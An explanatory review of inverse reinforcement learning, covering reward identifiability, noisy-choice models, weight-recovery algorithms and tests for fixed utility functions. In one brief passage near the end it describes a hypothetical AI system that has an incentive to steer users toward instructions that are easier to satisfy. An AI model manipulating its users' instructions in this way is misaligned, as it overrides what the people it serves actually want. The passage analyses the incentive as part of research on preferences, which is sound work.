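Reward B is reward A with a potential of 5 for carrying a parcel. Under both rewards, picking up a parcel and delivering it on the next step is worth 9 points, and picking it up and holding it forever is worth 0. We cannot determine from any observation of this robot whether it values a pick-up almost as much as a delivery or not at all.

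*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by a positive scale factor, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Optimal behavior reveals even less about the reward function than the full ranking would, because it shows only which policy comes first.

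### Choosing the environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the ambiguity into two parts. Representational ambiguity comes only from how we write the reward, such as its scale, and no experiment can remove it. Experimental ambiguity arises because one environment doesn't test everything, and changing the environment can remove it. Amin and Singh assume that rewards depend only on the state, which rules out reward B above.

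Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to location x. It may get a reward only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a location y on the way. An experimenter can find out which is true by moving the walls. In the example, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If its discount factor were 0.8, the reward at y would have to be at least 21% of the reward at x.

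If the experimenter can choose any rules for how actions lead to states, a few environments are enough to estimate the rewards. In the first stage, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to stay in. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst. In the second stage, the agent chooses in each remaining state between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter repeatedly halves the range of possible odds for each gamble until the agent is nearly indifferent. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 40%, the reward for staying lies 40% of the way from the worst state's reward to the best state's. For n states and an error of at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1, the number of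 environments is of order log(n/ε). The second stage takes about seven environments to reach an error of 1%.

Experimenters can rarely choose the rules so freely, so Amin and Singh also tested a case where they could only place walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They first tried 100 random mazes one at a time, with a range of settings for the inference method. Even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 points. They then let an algorithm pick each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that this greedy strategy needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

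All of this assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment. A person who sees that a wall has moved can plan a new route, but a trained network may make mistakes. Engineers could retrain it in each environment, but they would already know the reward they were training it on. Forced choices avoid part of this problem, because an experimenter can change the options without changing how the world works.

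### Why noisy choices say more than perfect ones

A perfect maximizer's choices show which option is best but not by how much. In the first environment, an agent with w = 0.35 behaves exactly like one with w = 0.65, however many times we watch it. A noisy agent makes some mistakes more often than others, and we can infer from those frequencies how much better one option is than another.

Suppose a noisy agent picks (7, 7) in 71% of trials, (10, 0) in 26% and (0, 10) in 3.5%. The odds of 71 to 26 have a logarithm of 1, and those of 71 to 3.5 have a logarithm of 3, so the logit choice rule gives two equations:

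(7 − 10w) / noise = 1

(7 − 10(1 − w)) / noise = 3

The solution is w = 0.6 with a noise of 1. The noisy agent's behavior determines its weights exactly, whereas an optimal agent's behavior in the same environment would only narrow w to between 0.3 and 0.7.

We found a value for the noise only because we made the weights sum to 1. Weights of 1.2 and 0.8 with a noise of 2 would produce the same choices and the same exchange rate of 1.5. Likewise, Skalse and Abate found that an observer who is wrong only about the amount of noise still recovers a reward function that ranks all policies correctly.

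Cherukuri and Lala give a bound on how many noisy comparisons it takes to estimate the weights. With d objectives, a number of order

d · log(1/δ) / ε²

is enough to bring the estimated weight vector within about ε of the true one, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the number of comparisons, and halving the error quadruples it. The bound relies on several assumptions:

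- A single linear weight vector produces all the choices.
- The noise follows the logit rule.
- The differences in return between the options are bounded.
- These differences span all d dimensions, so that no combination of the objectives goes untested.

The delivery robot shows how the last assumption can fail. If we count pick-ups, steps of holding and deliveries as three objectives, reward A has weights of 0, 0 and 10, and reward B has weights of 4.5, −0.5 and 5. Both give the same total for every policy that starts with the robot empty. The vector returns therefore all lie in a plane, and the data can't determine the component of the weights perpendicular to it.

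The proof also has a gap. It requires the error in the fitted loss to be of order ε², and by its own formula, the number of comparisons needed for this grows as 1/ε⁴. The bound is probably still right, since 1/ε² is the usual rate for logistic regression.

In a small test, Cherukuri and Lala simulated a thermostat that trades energy efficiency against comfort. The true weights were 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for comfort, and the average estimates were 0.232 and 0.768. They describe this as high fidelity, but the error is larger when the weights are expressed as an exchange rate. One unit of comfort is worth 2.3 units of energy efficiency under the true weights and 3.3 under the estimated ones, which is 42% too high.

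### Two discount rates or two sets of rules

Noise alone doesn't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximize their reward plus a bonus for randomness, which they measure by entropy. Such an agent follows the logit rule: the probability of an action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ is the size of the bonus. Their first theorem says that an observed policy π fits every reward function of the form

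f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v can assign any number to each state. This leaves one free number per state. The delivery robot has two states with two actions each, so it has four unknown rewards. Its policy gives us only two independent probabilities, which leaves two numbers undetermined.

Q combines the immediate reward with the value of future rewards. Cao and colleagues' second theorem separates them by using two agents with the same reward function but different discount rates or transition rules (the probabilities that an action leads to each state). If these differ enough, the agents' policies determine the reward function up to a constant.

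At a discount factor of 0.9, a parcel that the robot picks up and never delivers is worth nothing under either reward. At 0.5, it is still worth nothing under reward A, but it is worth 4 points under reward B, because the later penalties for holding it count for less. Changing the transition rules can also help tell the rewards apart. If we break the gripper so that every pick-up fails, a robot that gets 4.5 points for trying will keep trying. But if it gets the points only when it ends up with a parcel, breaking the gripper doesn't help. When rewards depend on the resulting state, potential shaping doesn't change optimal behavior under any transition rules.

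If the agent has a deadline, observing a second agent is sometimes unnecessary. The agent's behavior changes as the deadline approaches because it has less future reward to consider. Cao and colleagues show that these changes can be enough to identify the reward if it doesn't change over time, the observer knows the reward at the end, and the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) gives a test for whether the two cases differ enough. It uses the matrix I − γT, where I is the identity matrix, γ is the discount factor and T holds the transition probabilities for one action. For each action, the two agents' matrices are placed side by side, and the results for all the actions are stacked into one large matrix. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to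 a constant exactly when this large matrix has rank 2n − 1. If only the discount factor differs, it is enough that the differences between the actions' transition matrices have rank n − 1, as they do for the delivery robot.

If part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything the agent does, optimal behavior cannot determine the weights, no matter how many agents we observe. A robot that gets 5 extra points on every sunny day behaves like one that doesn't, because neither can affect the weather.

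Limiting what the reward can depend on helps determine it. Rolland and colleagues extend their condition to rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features, and the condition is easier to satisfy with fewer features. For example, if we know that holding a parcel has no reward or penalty of its own, we can rule out reward B without a second agent. The required rank for two agents is 2n + d − 1 if the features can add up to a constant. If they can't, it is 2n + d, and the weights are then fully determined. But both papers treat λ as known. If it isn't, the overall scale of the reward remains unknown, as in the three-policy example.

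### When the model of the agent is wrong

The results above assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into behavior. Different mistakes about this affect the inferred weights differently.

Suppose the observer assumes the agent always chooses optimally, but the agent is the noisy one with w = 0.6. A single choice of (10, 0), which this agent makes about a quarter of the time, would lead the observer to conclude that w is at least 0.7. After the observer had seen the agent choose all three options, no w would fit. Skalse and Abate prove that inference based on perfect optimality is not robust to any error in that assumption.

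The logit model is more robust. If the agent picks the best action more often than any other, an observer who assumes logit noise will still infer a reward function with the right optimal policies for that environment, but the tradeoff weights can be wrong. Suppose an agent with w = 0.65 picks the best policy 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time, regardless of how bad they are. Because the agent makes both mistakes equally often, the logit model gives w = 0.5. With that weight, the observer correctly identifies (7, 7) as the best policy in the first environment, but predicts that the agent will favor (6, 6) in the second, where the agent favors (10, 0).

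A wrong discount factor can also distort an exchange rate. At the service robot's discount factor of 0.995, a collision ten seconds away counts for about 5% of its full penalty of 50 points. An observer who assumed 0.996 would think it counts for 9%, and so would infer a full penalty of only 27 points to explain the same behavior.

When the rewards are unknown, the error can be much larger. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in the opposite way. A distance of 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transition rules, no method based on the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true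 rewards.

Suppose the delivery robot gets 1 point per delivery and has a discount factor of 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. Apart from small corrections, the observer can explain the robot's behavior by a reward of 1 point per delivery. A reward of 910 points for picking up a parcel, −90 for each step of holding it and −999 for delivering it explains the behavior equally well. These large numbers cancel out at a discount factor of 0.91, but not at 0.90, where picking up a parcel and never delivering it is worth 100 points. An agent with the true discount factor that maximized this reward would therefore keep its parcel.

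This is a worst case, and an observer who allowed rewards only for deliveries could not make the mistake. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one is still included. Naming the objectives limits the reward functions in this way, which is why the error for the service robot was a factor of two rather than a complete reversal.

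Observers can also be wrong about which options the agent had. If an agent with w = 0.55 picks (10, 0) because it cannot reach (7, 7), an observer who thinks it could will infer a weight of at least 0.7. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Freedman and colleagues found such errors to be sometimes catastrophic. It also describes experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

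## How do algorithms recover weights from an agent's trajectories?

Most algorithms for recovering weights start with a guess, then repeatedly work out how an agent with those weights would behave, compare the result with the recorded behavior, and adjust the weights. They differ mainly in what they compare and in how often they have to train a new agent. Unless stated otherwise, the observer knows the objectives, can measure how much of each the agent earned, and assumes linear scalarization.

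### Matching the average return

One approach is to look for weights whose best policy earns the same vector return as the agent. In 2018, Ikenaga and Arai did this with the projection method, which Abbeel and Ng had developed in 2004 for learning from demonstrations. The observer needs recorded trajectories and a simulator of the environment. The standard version works like this:

1. Average the recorded trajectories to get the agent's vector return.
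2. Pick starting weights and train a policy that maximizes the weighted sum.
3. Mix the policies trained so far to get as close as possible to the agent's return.
4. Use the remaining gap as the new weights, train another policy, and go back to step 3 until the gap is negligible.

In the environment from the last section, the possible returns are (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10), and our agent picks (7, 7). If we start with all the weight on the first objective, the trained policy gets (10, 0). Subtracting this from the agent's return leaves a gap of (−3, 7), and a policy trained with the gap as its weights gets (0, 10). An equal mixture of the two policies averages (5, 5), which leaves a gap of (2, 2). A policy trained with these equal weights gets (7, 7), the same as the agent, so the method stops and outputs w = 0.5.

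According to *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024), Ikenaga and Arai's version draws candidate weights at random instead of computing them from the gap. Both methods require training an agent from scratch in every round.

In 2022, Takayama and Arai replaced the projection step with multiplicative weights and trained the policies with deep reinforcement learning. After each round, the observer raises the weight on any objective where the trained policy earned less than the agent, and lowers it where the policy earned more. In a simple form, the update is

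wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp(η(Vᵢ − V̂ᵢ))

where V is the agent's return, V̂ is the trained policy's return and η is a step size. The observer then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Unlike the gaps in the projection method, these weights can never become negative.

With a step size of 0.1 and a starting value of w = 0.9, two updates take w to 0.77 and then 0.55, where the trained policy earns (7, 7) and the search ends. Starting from 0.1, the search ends at 0.45. Any w from 0.3 to 0.7 reproduces the agent's behavior, and which of these values the search returns depends on where it starts.

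Lu and colleagues object that neither method allows for suboptimal demonstrations. For example, the noisy agent from the last section has w = 0.6 and picks (7, 7) about 71% of the time. Its average return is about (7.5, 5.3), which no single policy in this environment earns. The update raises the estimate of w when it is below 0.7, where the trained policy earns (7, 7), and lowers it when it is above 0.7, where the policy earns (10, 0). With small steps, the estimate settles near 0.7, which makes a unit of the first objective worth 2.3 units of the second instead of the true 1.5.

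Inverse multi-objective optimization is a related approach from operations research. The observer writes the agent's objectives and constraints as equations, then solves for the weights that make its recorded decisions as close to optimal as possible. This avoids training agents, but it only works when the whole decision problem can be written down. Dong and Zeng describe a 2014 study in which Chan and colleagues inferred weights on known criteria from a single noisy decision. In cancer therapy, the inferred weights led to clinically acceptable treatments, but quite different weights might have done so too, so this result doesn't show that the inferred weights were correct. Dong and Zeng's own method uses many noisy decisions and can also infer unknown parts of the objectives or constraints.

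### Training a network to work backwards

Lu and colleagues avoid retraining by preparing for every possible agent in advance. They call their method dynamic weight-based preference inference. It has three stages:

1. Train one agent to act well under many different weights. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws new weights and gives them to the agent as an input.
2. Run the trained agent at each point on a grid of weights and record what it earns.
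3. Train a second network to predict the weights from the recorded returns, by minimizing the mean squared error.

The observer infers another agent's weights by feeding that agent's average return into the second network, which takes a fraction of a second. Lu and colleagues prepare the network for imperfect agents by making half of the training demonstrations suboptimal, with the agent choosing at random among its few best actions.

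When several weights lead to the same behavior, a network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict their average. If the training weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the ideal prediction is 0.5 for an agent that earns (7, 7) and 0.85 for one that earns (10, 0). An agent with w = 0.69 earns (7, 7), so its predicted weight would also be 0.5. Lu and colleagues count this prediction as correct because both weights produce the same policy. They also offer a proof of correctness that relies on the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. But the theorem applies only if each return corresponds to a single set of weights, and here many weights produce the same return.

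In an earlier summary of the method, Lu (2023), in *Preference Inference from Demonstration in Multi-objective Multi-agent Decision Making*, compared it with the projection and multiplicative-weights methods on a traffic task and an item-gathering game. The table shows how much lower its mean squared error was:

| Task | Demonstrations | Compared with projection | Compared with multiplicative weights |
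|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Optimal | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Traffic | Suboptimal | 94.1% | 99.8% |
| Item gathering | Optimal | 85.9% | 98.1% |
| Item gathering | Suboptimal | 83.8% | 98.9% |

These percentages imply that the multiplicative-weights method had roughly 7 to 35 times the error of the older projection method, but they don't give the absolute size of any error.

The comparison also favors the new method because its network was trained on demonstrations with the same mix of optimal and suboptimal behavior. The network could infer the wrong weights for an agent that makes different mistakes. This is less of a problem for engineers studying an agent they trained themselves, since they can produce the examples with the same training algorithm. When the demonstrations come from people, it is harder to know which mistakes to simulate. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective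 Residential Energy Management* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024) applied the method to households that trade cost against comfort.

### Scoring each action

The methods so far reduce a trajectory to its total return, which discards information about individual decisions. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, used those decisions to personalize a robot that searches simulated houses for an object. They first trained a single policy that takes the weights as an input. They then looked for the weights that made a person's recorded actions most probable, by minimizing

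loss(w) = −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, w)

where π is the policy's probability of taking the person's action aₜ in state sₜ. The policy stays fixed, so the search only has to adjust five numbers: the weights on saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe. Hwang and colleagues ran the search from several starting points and averaged the results.

Hwang and colleagues compared the inferred weights with weights that experts had chosen for five scenarios. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. A single demonstration gave a similarity of 0.707, which is lower than it sounds because guessing equal weights can score higher. For a robot that must stay quiet at night, for example, they suggest weights of 0 on time, 0.3 on exploration and 0.7 on safety, and equal weights would score 0.76 against those.

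Asking people to compare trajectories worked better. Hwang and colleagues showed people two pairs of trajectories, with different weights for each pair, and asked which pair they preferred. After 25 such comparisons, the similarity was 0.935. When people compared single trajectories, the similarity was 0.358 after 50 comparisons and 0.897 after 500.

The weights inferred from demonstrations were also spread more evenly across the objectives than those inferred from comparisons. Hwang and colleagues suggest this could be because several similar sets of weights can produce the same trajectory. Their results for the trained robot suggest that even quite different weights can be hard to tell apart. Its trips averaged 51.8 steps when saving time had priority and 51.9 when safety did, so an observer couldn't tell from a trip's length alone which objective the weights favored.

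They also asked ChatGPT to turn a written description of each scenario into weights. The best version's weights had a similarity of 0.614 to the experts', lower than that of the weights recovered from a demonstration. But when people judged which of two trajectories suited a scenario, they picked the intended one slightly more often with ChatGPT's weights (60% of the time) than with the demonstration's (55.6%). Guessing would give 50%.

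### Keeping a range of answers

Bayesian inference gives a probability to every possible set of weights instead of picking one. The observer starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each set of weights is before seeing any behavior, and updates it with

P(w | trajectories) ∝ P(w) × P(trajectories | w)

The last term requires a model of how the agent makes mistakes. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) uses a model with a parameter for how suboptimal the demonstrations are. The observer then asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories, chosen to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. With more than a few objectives, calculating the probability of every set of weights is impractical. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) therefore uses the Metropolis-Hastings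 algorithm, a random walk that visits each set of weights in proportion to its probability.

If a perfect maximizer picks (7, 7) and the prior is uniform, every w from 0.3 to 0.7 remains equally likely. For the noisy agent with w = 0.6, 100 choices narrow the estimate to about 0.6 ± 0.04 with 95% probability if the observer knows the amount of noise. An observer who assumed half the true noise would get about 0.64. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) that they could infer preferences accurately even from an agent that pursued them imperfectly.

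### The right routes and the wrong weights

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an algorithm could recover known weights in two simulated environments. Their objectives represent human values such as sustainability, and an agent's weights are its "value system." They assume that:

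- An agent's score on each objective is the sum of its rewards at each step.
- Its overall score is a weighted sum with no negative weights.
- It chooses actions by that score, and lets other considerations matter only in a tie.

Their algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and computes a policy that favors actions with higher expected weighted reward. It then counts how often this policy takes each action in each state, and compares the counts with the agent's. The update is

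w ← w − η Σ (n̂(s, a) − n(s, a)) R(s, a)

where n̂ and n are the policy's and the agent's counts, R is the list of rewards for each objective, and η is a step size. Multiplying each count by its rewards and adding everything up gives a vector return, so the sum is the difference between the policy's return and the agent's. The algorithm therefore stops changing the weights when the returns match, just as the projection method does.

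In the first environment, firefighters balance professionalism against proximity, defined here as saving as many lives as possible no matter what. The algorithm recovered all six sets of weights almost perfectly. For example, it estimated true weights of (0.2, 0.8) as (0.200, 0.800).

This test was close to ideal. The simulated firefighters choose somewhat randomly, in exactly the way the algorithm assumes, and noisy choices reveal how much better one action is than another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also calculated the counts from the firefighters' actual policies, which avoids the sampling error of a limited set of recorded trajectories.

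The second environment, Roadworld, is based on part of Shanghai's road network and has 714 road segments. Drivers choose routes by sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (avoiding fast roads) and efficiency (short travel time), and they always take the best route for their weights. The algorithm found weights that reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly, apart from ties between equally good routes. Yet the weights themselves were sometimes far off. These are the results for three of the ten drivers, with weights and scores in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency:

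| True weights | Inferred weights | Driver's average scores |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | (−6.80, −8.99, −4.82) |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | (−6.80, −8.99, −4.82) |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | (−6.77, −9.06, −4.81) |

The driver in the first row doesn't care about fuel, but the inferred weights make a unit of sustainability worth a third of a unit of efficiency. They also make a unit of comfort worth 0.91 units of efficiency, when the true figure is 0.49. Even so, a policy with the inferred weights had average scores of −6.80, −8.86 and −4.82, almost the same as the driver's. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to random starting points and ties.

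They attribute the wrong weights to the correlation between fuel use and travel time. Roads that save time tend to save fuel too, so a driver who wants to save fuel often takes the same route as one who wants to save time. In the table, the driver in the first row ignores fuel and the one in the last row ignores time, but their average scores are nearly identical. Their routes must differ somewhere, since the algorithm inferred different weights for them.

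Suppose that fuel cost were exactly k times the time cost T on every route. The two objectives would then contribute

w_fuel · kT + w_time · T = (k · w_fuel + w_time) · T

to a route's total cost. The driver's choices would depend only on how the sum in brackets compares with the weight on comfort, so no observer could tell how much of it came from fuel and how much from time. In Roadworld, the correlation is imperfect, which is why the algorithm gets the weights partly right.

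An error of Δw in the weights changes the difference between two routes' scores by Δw · (V − V′), where V and V′ are the routes' vector returns. The choice between them changes only if this is large enough to reverse which route scores higher. Because the number of routes is finite and the best one often wins by some margin, many errors don't change the choice. Once the inferred weights produce the same routes as the agent's, the algorithm gets no signal to adjust the weights further.

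The errors do affect other predictions. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used the inferred weights to rank 1,000 random pairs of trajectories, they ranked 95% correctly for the driver in the first row, even though the weights had reproduced that driver's routes perfectly. The errors would matter more if fuel and time were less closely correlated. For example, suppose a new road saved one unit of time but used four extra units of fuel. The driver would take it because they care only about time, but the inferred weights predict that they would refuse.

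A small weight error can also lead to a large error in predicted behavior. In the three-policy environment, an agent with w = 0.69 picks (7, 7). An observer who estimated 0.71 would be off by only 0.02 but would predict (10, 0), which gets nothing on the second objective. By the agent's own weights, (10, 0) is only slightly worse, at 6.9 against 7. Similar behavior doesn't guarantee a low weight error either, so the Roadworld weights are acceptable for imitating a driver but not for learning whether the driver cares about fuel.

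### When the objectives must be learned too

Often the observer can name an objective, such as the comfort of a road, but has no formula for measuring it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore learn a reward function for each objective before they infer any weights. They train a neural network on pairs of trajectories, each labeled with a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one trajectory is than the other on that objective.

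Knowing only which trajectory is better doesn't determine the weights, because doubling every comfort score leaves all comparisons of comfort the same but halves the weight needed to explain the same driver's behavior. Giving each comparison a number fixes the units, because under the logit rule a one-unit difference in comfort always corresponds to 0.73. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the network fits these numbers perfectly, and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, then the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect any choice. If the reward is a weighted sum of p known features, p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can be enough to determine the reward.

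In practice they used far more pairs, 10,000 for each objective in the firefighter environment and 7,000 in Roadworld. They then combined the learned objectives with a range of known weights and checked whether the totals ranked random pairs of trajectories correctly. The accuracy was at least 98.7% in the firefighter environment and 100% in Roadworld. Roadworld was an easy case because the network received fuel use, comfort cost and travel time as inputs, and only had to learn which one each objective depended on. Using the learned objectives barely changed the inferred weights in either environment, so the learned objectives didn't cause the errors in Roadworld.

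For human data, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate each trajectory, then using the ratings to calculate its scores for values such as comfort and sustainability. The inferred weights would then be exchange rates between rating points. If people used a wide range of ratings for comfort and a narrow one for sustainability, the weights would change even if the drivers behaved the same way.

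### Several agents with different weights

If trajectories come from several agents, fitting one set of weights to all of them can produce weights that describe none of them, as the last section showed. If the observer knows which trajectories belong to which agent, the simplest solution is to fit each agent separately, but some agents may have only a few trajectories. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) addresses this with priors that describe how similar the agents are likely to be, so that data about one agent also inform the estimates for others.

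The objectives may also differ between agents. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a separate reward function for each teacher who compares the agent's behaviors, using only that teacher's answers. Teachers don't have to agree on what comfort means, for example, but this makes their weights on comfort harder to compare.

In their study of societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead assume that agents roughly agree about what each objective means but weight the objectives differently. Their algorithm sorts the agents into clusters, with one set of weights for each cluster. It alternates between two steps:

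1. Assign each agent to the cluster whose weights best predict its choices.
2. Adjust the clusters' weights, and the objectives they all share, to predict the choices of the agents assigned to them.

Meanwhile, the algorithm trains a policy that takes the weights as an input. It regularly has agents compare trajectories from this policy, to also test the inferred weights on the behavior they lead to.

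The algorithm was tested on 15 simulated firefighters with five different sets of weights, and on 28 simulated car drivers with 14 sets. It found four or five clusters of firefighters and correctly predicted 96.8% of the choices it hadn't been trained on. For the drivers, it predicted 90.8% of choices but found only four to six clusters, so several drivers with different weights must have shared a cluster. In some runs, two clusters had different preferences but led to the same policy. The prediction scores don't show how close the inferred weights were to the true ones.

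For some purposes, the observer doesn't need to determine anyone's exact weights. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) combined demonstrations of different social norms and kept a probability distribution over the weights, which let them adjust an agent to different preferences interactively.

All of these methods give each agent a single, fixed set of weights. Hwang and colleagues state this assumption and list changing preferences as future work. In their study of individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a driver who usually favors efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas. Their algorithm would look for one compromise between the two. An observer could adapt the clustering method by assigning trajectories, rather than agents, to clusters, which would let one driver have several sets of weights. But two sets can always fit the recorded trajectories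 at least as well as one, so the observer would also have to check that the second set improves predictions of new trajectories.

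## What would show that an agent follows one fixed utility function?

An agent follows one fixed utility function if a single assignment of numbers to outcomes explains its choices, however someone presents the options. Most algorithms for recovering weights assume something narrower, namely that the function is a weighted sum. When an agent's choices don't fit a weighted sum, there are several other possibilities:

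| Hypothesis | Pattern of choices it predicts |
|---|---|
| Constant linear weights | The exchange rate is the same whatever amounts the agent has |
| One nonlinear utility function | The exchange rate depends on the amounts, and on nothing else |
| A strict priority order | No gain on a lower objective makes up for any loss on a higher one |
| Incomplete preferences | Some pairs of options are in a standoff that a small improvement to one of them doesn't break |
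| Weights that depend on context | The exchange rate changes when the wording, menu or situation changes but the outcomes don't |

### Exchange rates that change under one utility function

Suppose an agent has x units of one good and y of another, and its utility function is

U = 3 ln x + ln y

A little more x adds utility at a rate of 3/x, and a little more y at a rate of 1/y. One unit of x is therefore worth 3y/x units of y:

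| Amounts (x, y) | Value of one unit of x, in units of y |
|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 3 |
| (10, 20) | 6 |
| (30, 10) | 1 |

The exchange rate varies sixfold, which rules out constant linear weights but not a single utility function.

When the agent has 10 units each of x and y, it refuses to give up one unit of x for two units of y, because the trade would lower its utility by 0.13. When it has 30 units of x and 10 of y, it accepts the same trade, because the trade would raise its utility by 0.08. An observer who doesn't know what the agent already has can easily mistake this for inconsistency.

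The exchange rate also depends on the size of the trade. At (10, 10), the agent would give up at most 2.5 units of y to gain one unit of x, but would require at least 3.7 units of y to give up one unit of x. Both rates approach 3 units of y per unit of x as the trades get smaller.

We can still make firm predictions from a nonlinear utility function. If utility has the form a ln x + b ln y, a tradeoff rate of 3 at (10, 10) implies a rate of 2 at (30, 20). A more flexible function could allow a different rate there, but it must give the same rate every time the agent returns to the same amounts.

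### Changing the question but not the outcomes

The most direct test for context-dependent weights is to keep the outcomes the same and change something else, such as the other options on the menu. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) defines menu-independence as the condition that if an agent finds X at least as good as Y on one menu, it does so on every menu that contains both.

People often don't choose as if they followed one fixed utility function. Suppose four products, A to D, run from cheap and basic to expensive and good. *Comparison-Based Choices* (2017) describes the compromise effect, in which people choose B more often from A, B and C, where it is the middle option, than from B, C and D, where it is the cheapest. Someone with a fixed ranking would prefer B to C on both menus, or C to B on both.

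Pooled data on many people can't show whether each person follows one fixed utility function, because anyone who ranks D first and B second will pick B from the menu without D and D from the menu with it. We can offer the same trained agent both menus many times. We can also use a stricter test that allows for noise. In any random utility model whose utilities don't depend on the menu, adding A to a choice between B and C can't make B more likely, because B now has to beat A as well. No such model can fit an agent that picks B 40% of the time without A and 50% of the time with it.

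Menu effects can be rational. A guest may take an apple from a full bowl but leave the last one out of politeness. Thorstad notes that the economist Amartya Sen challenged menu-independence in 1993. Here too, the observer has to decide in advance which outcomes count as the same.

Tests that change the wording need the same care, and enough trials to distinguish a real shift from chance. If an agent picks A in 50 of 100 trials under one wording and 60 of 100 under another, the gap is only 1.4 standard errors. With 1,000 trials per wording, the same 10-point gap would be 4.5 standard errors.

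Context can also be part of what an agent values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an AI system whose rewards depend on the user's current instruction, and which adds up its rewards across instructions. Its tradeoffs change with the instruction, but it has one utility function, so it has an incentive to steer the user toward instructions that are easier to satisfy. They contrast it with an agent that ranks outcomes only within a fixed schedule of instructions and has no preference between schedules. The two could behave identically under any given instruction. To tell them apart, we could offer the agent a chance to change the instruction in exchange for a small loss of reward. Only the agent that adds up rewards across instructions has a reason to accept.

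### Can a small improvement break a standoff?

Suppose an agent picks X half the time and Y the other half. It may value them equally, or it may have no settled way to compare them. Thornley (2023) separates these cases in *There are no coherence theorems* by slightly improving one option. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn when the egg comes with a dollar.

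Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap has incomplete preferences, because it neither prefers one of the options nor values them equally. Completeness is one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so no utility function can represent these preferences.

We can measure a gap in an agent's preferences by improving one option until the agent prefers it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines a creature that doesn't mind whether it trades between 10 and 15 blue balls for a red one. It has a range of exchange rates instead of a single one.

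The usual way to model incomplete preferences, according to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), is with a set of utility functions. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. For example, let the weight on apples be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, with the rest on oranges. The agent then has no preference between a bag with one apple and one orange and either three apples or three oranges. Yet it prefers a coin flip between three apples and three oranges to the bag, because under every weight the flip is worth 1.5 on average and the bag is worth 1. An agent with incomplete preferences could reasonably decline the flip, though, since it doesn't prefer either prize to the bag. The paper proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options can't satisfy both the independence axiom and a principle that rules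 out preferring a gamble to the bag when none of its prizes is preferred to the bag. Offering an agent the choice between the flip and the bag therefore tests whether a range of weights is the right model of its incomplete preferences.

Noise complicates the small-improvement test. If an improvement is worth a tenth of a noise unit, an agent with an ordinary utility function will choose the improved option 52.5% of the time instead of 50%. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 1,600 trials. A better test varies, over a wide range, the number of blue balls the creature must give up for a red ball. If the creature has one exchange rate and noisy choices, it will accept the trade steadily less often as that number rises. If it has a gap and chooses at random within it, its acceptance rate will drop to about half at 10 blue balls, stay flat, and drop again at 15.

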